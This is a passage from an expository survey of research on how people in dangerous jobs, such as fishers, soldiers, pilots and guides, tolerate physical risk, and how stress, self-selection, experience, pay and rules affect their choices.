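Fishing captains repeatedly decide whether a catch is worth going out in rough seas. *The Value of Statistical Life*, a study of Alaskan crab captains' decisions to fish or stay in port, estimated an average VSL of $4.00 million to $4.67 million, at least seven times the $565,000 figure for soldiers. For about 92% of the fishermen, the estimates were stable across the red king crab and snow crab fisheries. This is some evidence that a threshold inferred from one task may apply to another, though both tasks were crab fishing in Alaska.

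Sea urchin divers in California face great white sharks as well as bad weather and uncertain earnings. Records of their daily decisions to dive show that, on average, they do not seek risk. Their risk tolerance varies widely, and there is some evidence that divers who tolerate more physical risk also tolerate more financial risk. An operator might therefore learn something about experts' tolerance for physical danger from their choices about money, but the link is too uncertain for one measurement to replace the other.

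Most other evidence on fishers concerns money. *Are Commercial Fishers Risk-Lovers?* (2004) gave Swedish fishers hypothetical choices and classed 48% of them as broadly risk neutral, 26% as modestly risk averse and 26% as strongly risk averse. Fishers whose households depended more on fishing were closer to risk neutral. Expected utility predicts risk neutrality even for fairly large sums, so the risk aversion of about half the fishers is evidence against it. That risk aversion could come from loss aversion or from a risk-sensitive objective.

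Skippers in Cornwall were more willing to go out in high wind or waves if they had caught little recently, were the main earner at home or had a crew to support, according to ECO Magazine's *Fishers at Risk in ‘Perfect Storm’, Say Researchers*. Prospect theory can explain the effect of poor catches, because a skipper earning less than usual may gamble to get back to their usual income. But a skipper with bills to pay also gains more from the next catch, which raises b even without a reference point.

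Some researchers suspect that fishers aim for a target income on each trip. A captain who has not reached the target might stay out in a storm. If workers have a daily target, they should also stop earlier on days when they earn more per hour. Researchers can check this without asking anyone about danger. Several studies of workers have found this pattern, but economists still dispute the theory.

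### Fear, stress and fatigue

A person's risk attitude may also change from one day to the next. In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) had people in Afghanistan choose between gambles, compared their choices with military records of local violence, and asked some participants to recall frightening experiences. They found a preference for certainty that expected utility can't explain, and it was stronger among people who had both been exposed to violence and recalled something frightening.

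Vieider (2018), in a comment on *Violence and Risk Preference*, argues that careless or random answers could produce the same result as a preference for certainty. He designed new lists of choices to separate the two explanations, and the answers fit random choice better. Fear may therefore have made people's answers less consistent without making them value certainty more. An analyst who mistook this inconsistency for caution would set the wrong threshold.

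Laboratory studies suggest that stress and tiredness can have opposite effects on risk taking. Porcelli and Delgado (2009) found that people under acute stress from ice-cold water became more cautious about gains and bolder about losses, an exaggerated version of the reflection effect. McKenna and colleagues (2007) found that a night without sleep made people bolder about gains and more cautious about losses. Kandasamy and colleagues (2014) raised volunteers' levels of the stress hormone cortisol for eight days and found that the volunteers became more risk averse.

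These experiments used money and mostly ordinary volunteers, so the effects may differ in a cockpit. Operators still have a reason to record how long an expert has been awake or under strain. If a pilot turns back at a risk of 1 in 1,000 when rested but at a different risk after a night shift, the average of the two won't describe the pilot's risk tolerance in either state.

### What the studies compared

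Few studies of dangerous work set one model of risk attitudes against another.

| Study | Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hare and Smitheram | Simulator | Gain and loss frames | Fits prospect theory |
| Hunter | Questionnaire and games | Risk perception and tolerance | No model of choice tested |
| Sterchi and colleagues | Recorded decisions | Hazard levels and types of run | No model of risk attitudes tested |
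| Greenberg and colleagues | Recorded decisions and bonuses | Several statistical models | Assumes a trade-off between money and risk |
| *Are Commercial Fishers Risk-Lovers?* | Hypothetical choices | Risk neutrality and risk aversion | About half broadly risk neutral |
| Vieider | Choices between gambles | Preference for certainty and random choice | Favours random choice |

### Three explanations of boldness

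People in dangerous jobs can look bold because people who tolerate risk choose those jobs, because their skill lowers the real danger, or because surviving many times leads them to underestimate the danger.

The Army data give some of the strongest evidence for self-selection. At the same risk of 8 deaths per 1,000, the VSL was $2.81 million for men in non-combat jobs and $370,000 for men in combat jobs. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that soldiers who tolerate risk move into the more dangerous jobs. But someone may also have a low VSL because they need the money more or believe that the official death rate exaggerates their own danger.

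In a field experiment, fishers were less risk averse than people in other occupations. A comparison across countries suggests that selection explains such differences in Tanzania and Norway, whereas in Chile people seem to have adapted to the danger. Training can also select people. Hunter describes research in which US Navy flight students who took more risks in a test were slightly more likely to pass their training, though a study of 883 Air Force trainees found no such link.

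People who choose one danger don't necessarily seek out others. Ebert and Durbach (2022) cite experiments in which people who did adventure sports were not necessarily more risk-seeking than other people outside their sport, and note that many of them take careful precautions. An operator therefore can't assume that a pilot who climbs mountains at weekends will fly into cloud.

The evidence on skill is mixed. In Hunter's study, pilots with more flying time rated weather as less dangerous, and he acknowledges that it may have been less dangerous for them because of their skill. But *The link between attitude, risk perception, experience and behaviour*, which studied Australian private and recreational flying, found that older and more experienced pilots were no better at perceiving risk than others. They were also less confident, which suggests that experience doesn't always make pilots bolder.

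To test whether skill justifies a lower estimate of risk, researchers would need accident rates for pilots with different levels of experience flying in the same conditions. Hazard counts alone are not enough, because pilots who fly more have more chances to encounter hazards. In Hunter's data, total flying time correlated at 0.37 with reported hazards, which may reflect exposure rather than poor judgement.

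Underestimation of risk is easier to detect when a whole occupation does it. *Perceptions of Occupational Risk by US Commercial Fishermen* reports a survey of 233 captains at sea off the coast of Maine. They consistently rated their risk as average, although commercial fishing has one of the highest death rates of any American occupation. Skill might make an individual captain safer than the rest, but a representative sample of captains can't all be safer than captains in general, so some of them must have been wrong.

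Experience could explain why captains underestimate the risk of a fatal accident. Most captains who answer a survey have never had one on board, and small samples of experience usually leave out rare disasters. But these captains may never have understood the danger, in which case they would have given the same low estimates on their first day. Following new captains for several years would show whether their estimates fall with each safe season.

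Bad experiences can also make people more careful. In another of Hunter's games, pilots could fly between two thunderstorms or take a longer route around them. In the first ten flights, 61% chose at least one gap of 20 miles or less, and anyone who tried a gap that narrow met severe turbulence. In the next ten flights, the share fell to 38%. Pilots can learn this lesson in minutes in a game, where the penalty is lost points, but in real flying they may never get the warning or may not survive it.

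### Rules, employers and pay

An employer can change how people behave without changing their attitude to risk. Suppose a crab captain has a VSL of $4.3 million and would lose a $20,000 catch to rival boats by waiting for a storm to pass. If the captain trades risk for money at the same rate when the risks are larger, he or she will accept up to about a 1 in 215 chance of death to avoid that loss. If the captain instead has a guaranteed quota and waiting costs only $2,000, the limit is about 1 in 2,150. Someone who compared the two records without knowing the rules would conclude that one captain was reckless and the other careful.

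The captain's decision also puts the crew at risk. If crew members can't refuse to sail, we can't infer from the record what risks they would accept. A soldier's bonus depends on how badly the Army needs people in that job. When a higher bonus accompanies a higher death rate, a soldier may re-enlist at a risk they would previously have refused, even though they value safety as much as before.

Passengers can have a similar effect on pilots. In the United States, passengers are aboard more often in crashes where a pilot without an instrument flight plan entered cloud than in other private flying accidents. They may pressure the pilot to continue, but trips with passengers could also differ in distance, purpose or weather. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving pilots the same simulated flight with and without a passenger who wants to get home.

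Rules, such as a legal minimum for visibility or a guiding team's list of open runs, can also hide how much risk an expert would accept. Analysts can ask guides which closed runs they would have opened and which open runs they would have closed. The answers are hypothetical, but they concern runs the guides know well and conditions they assessed that morning.
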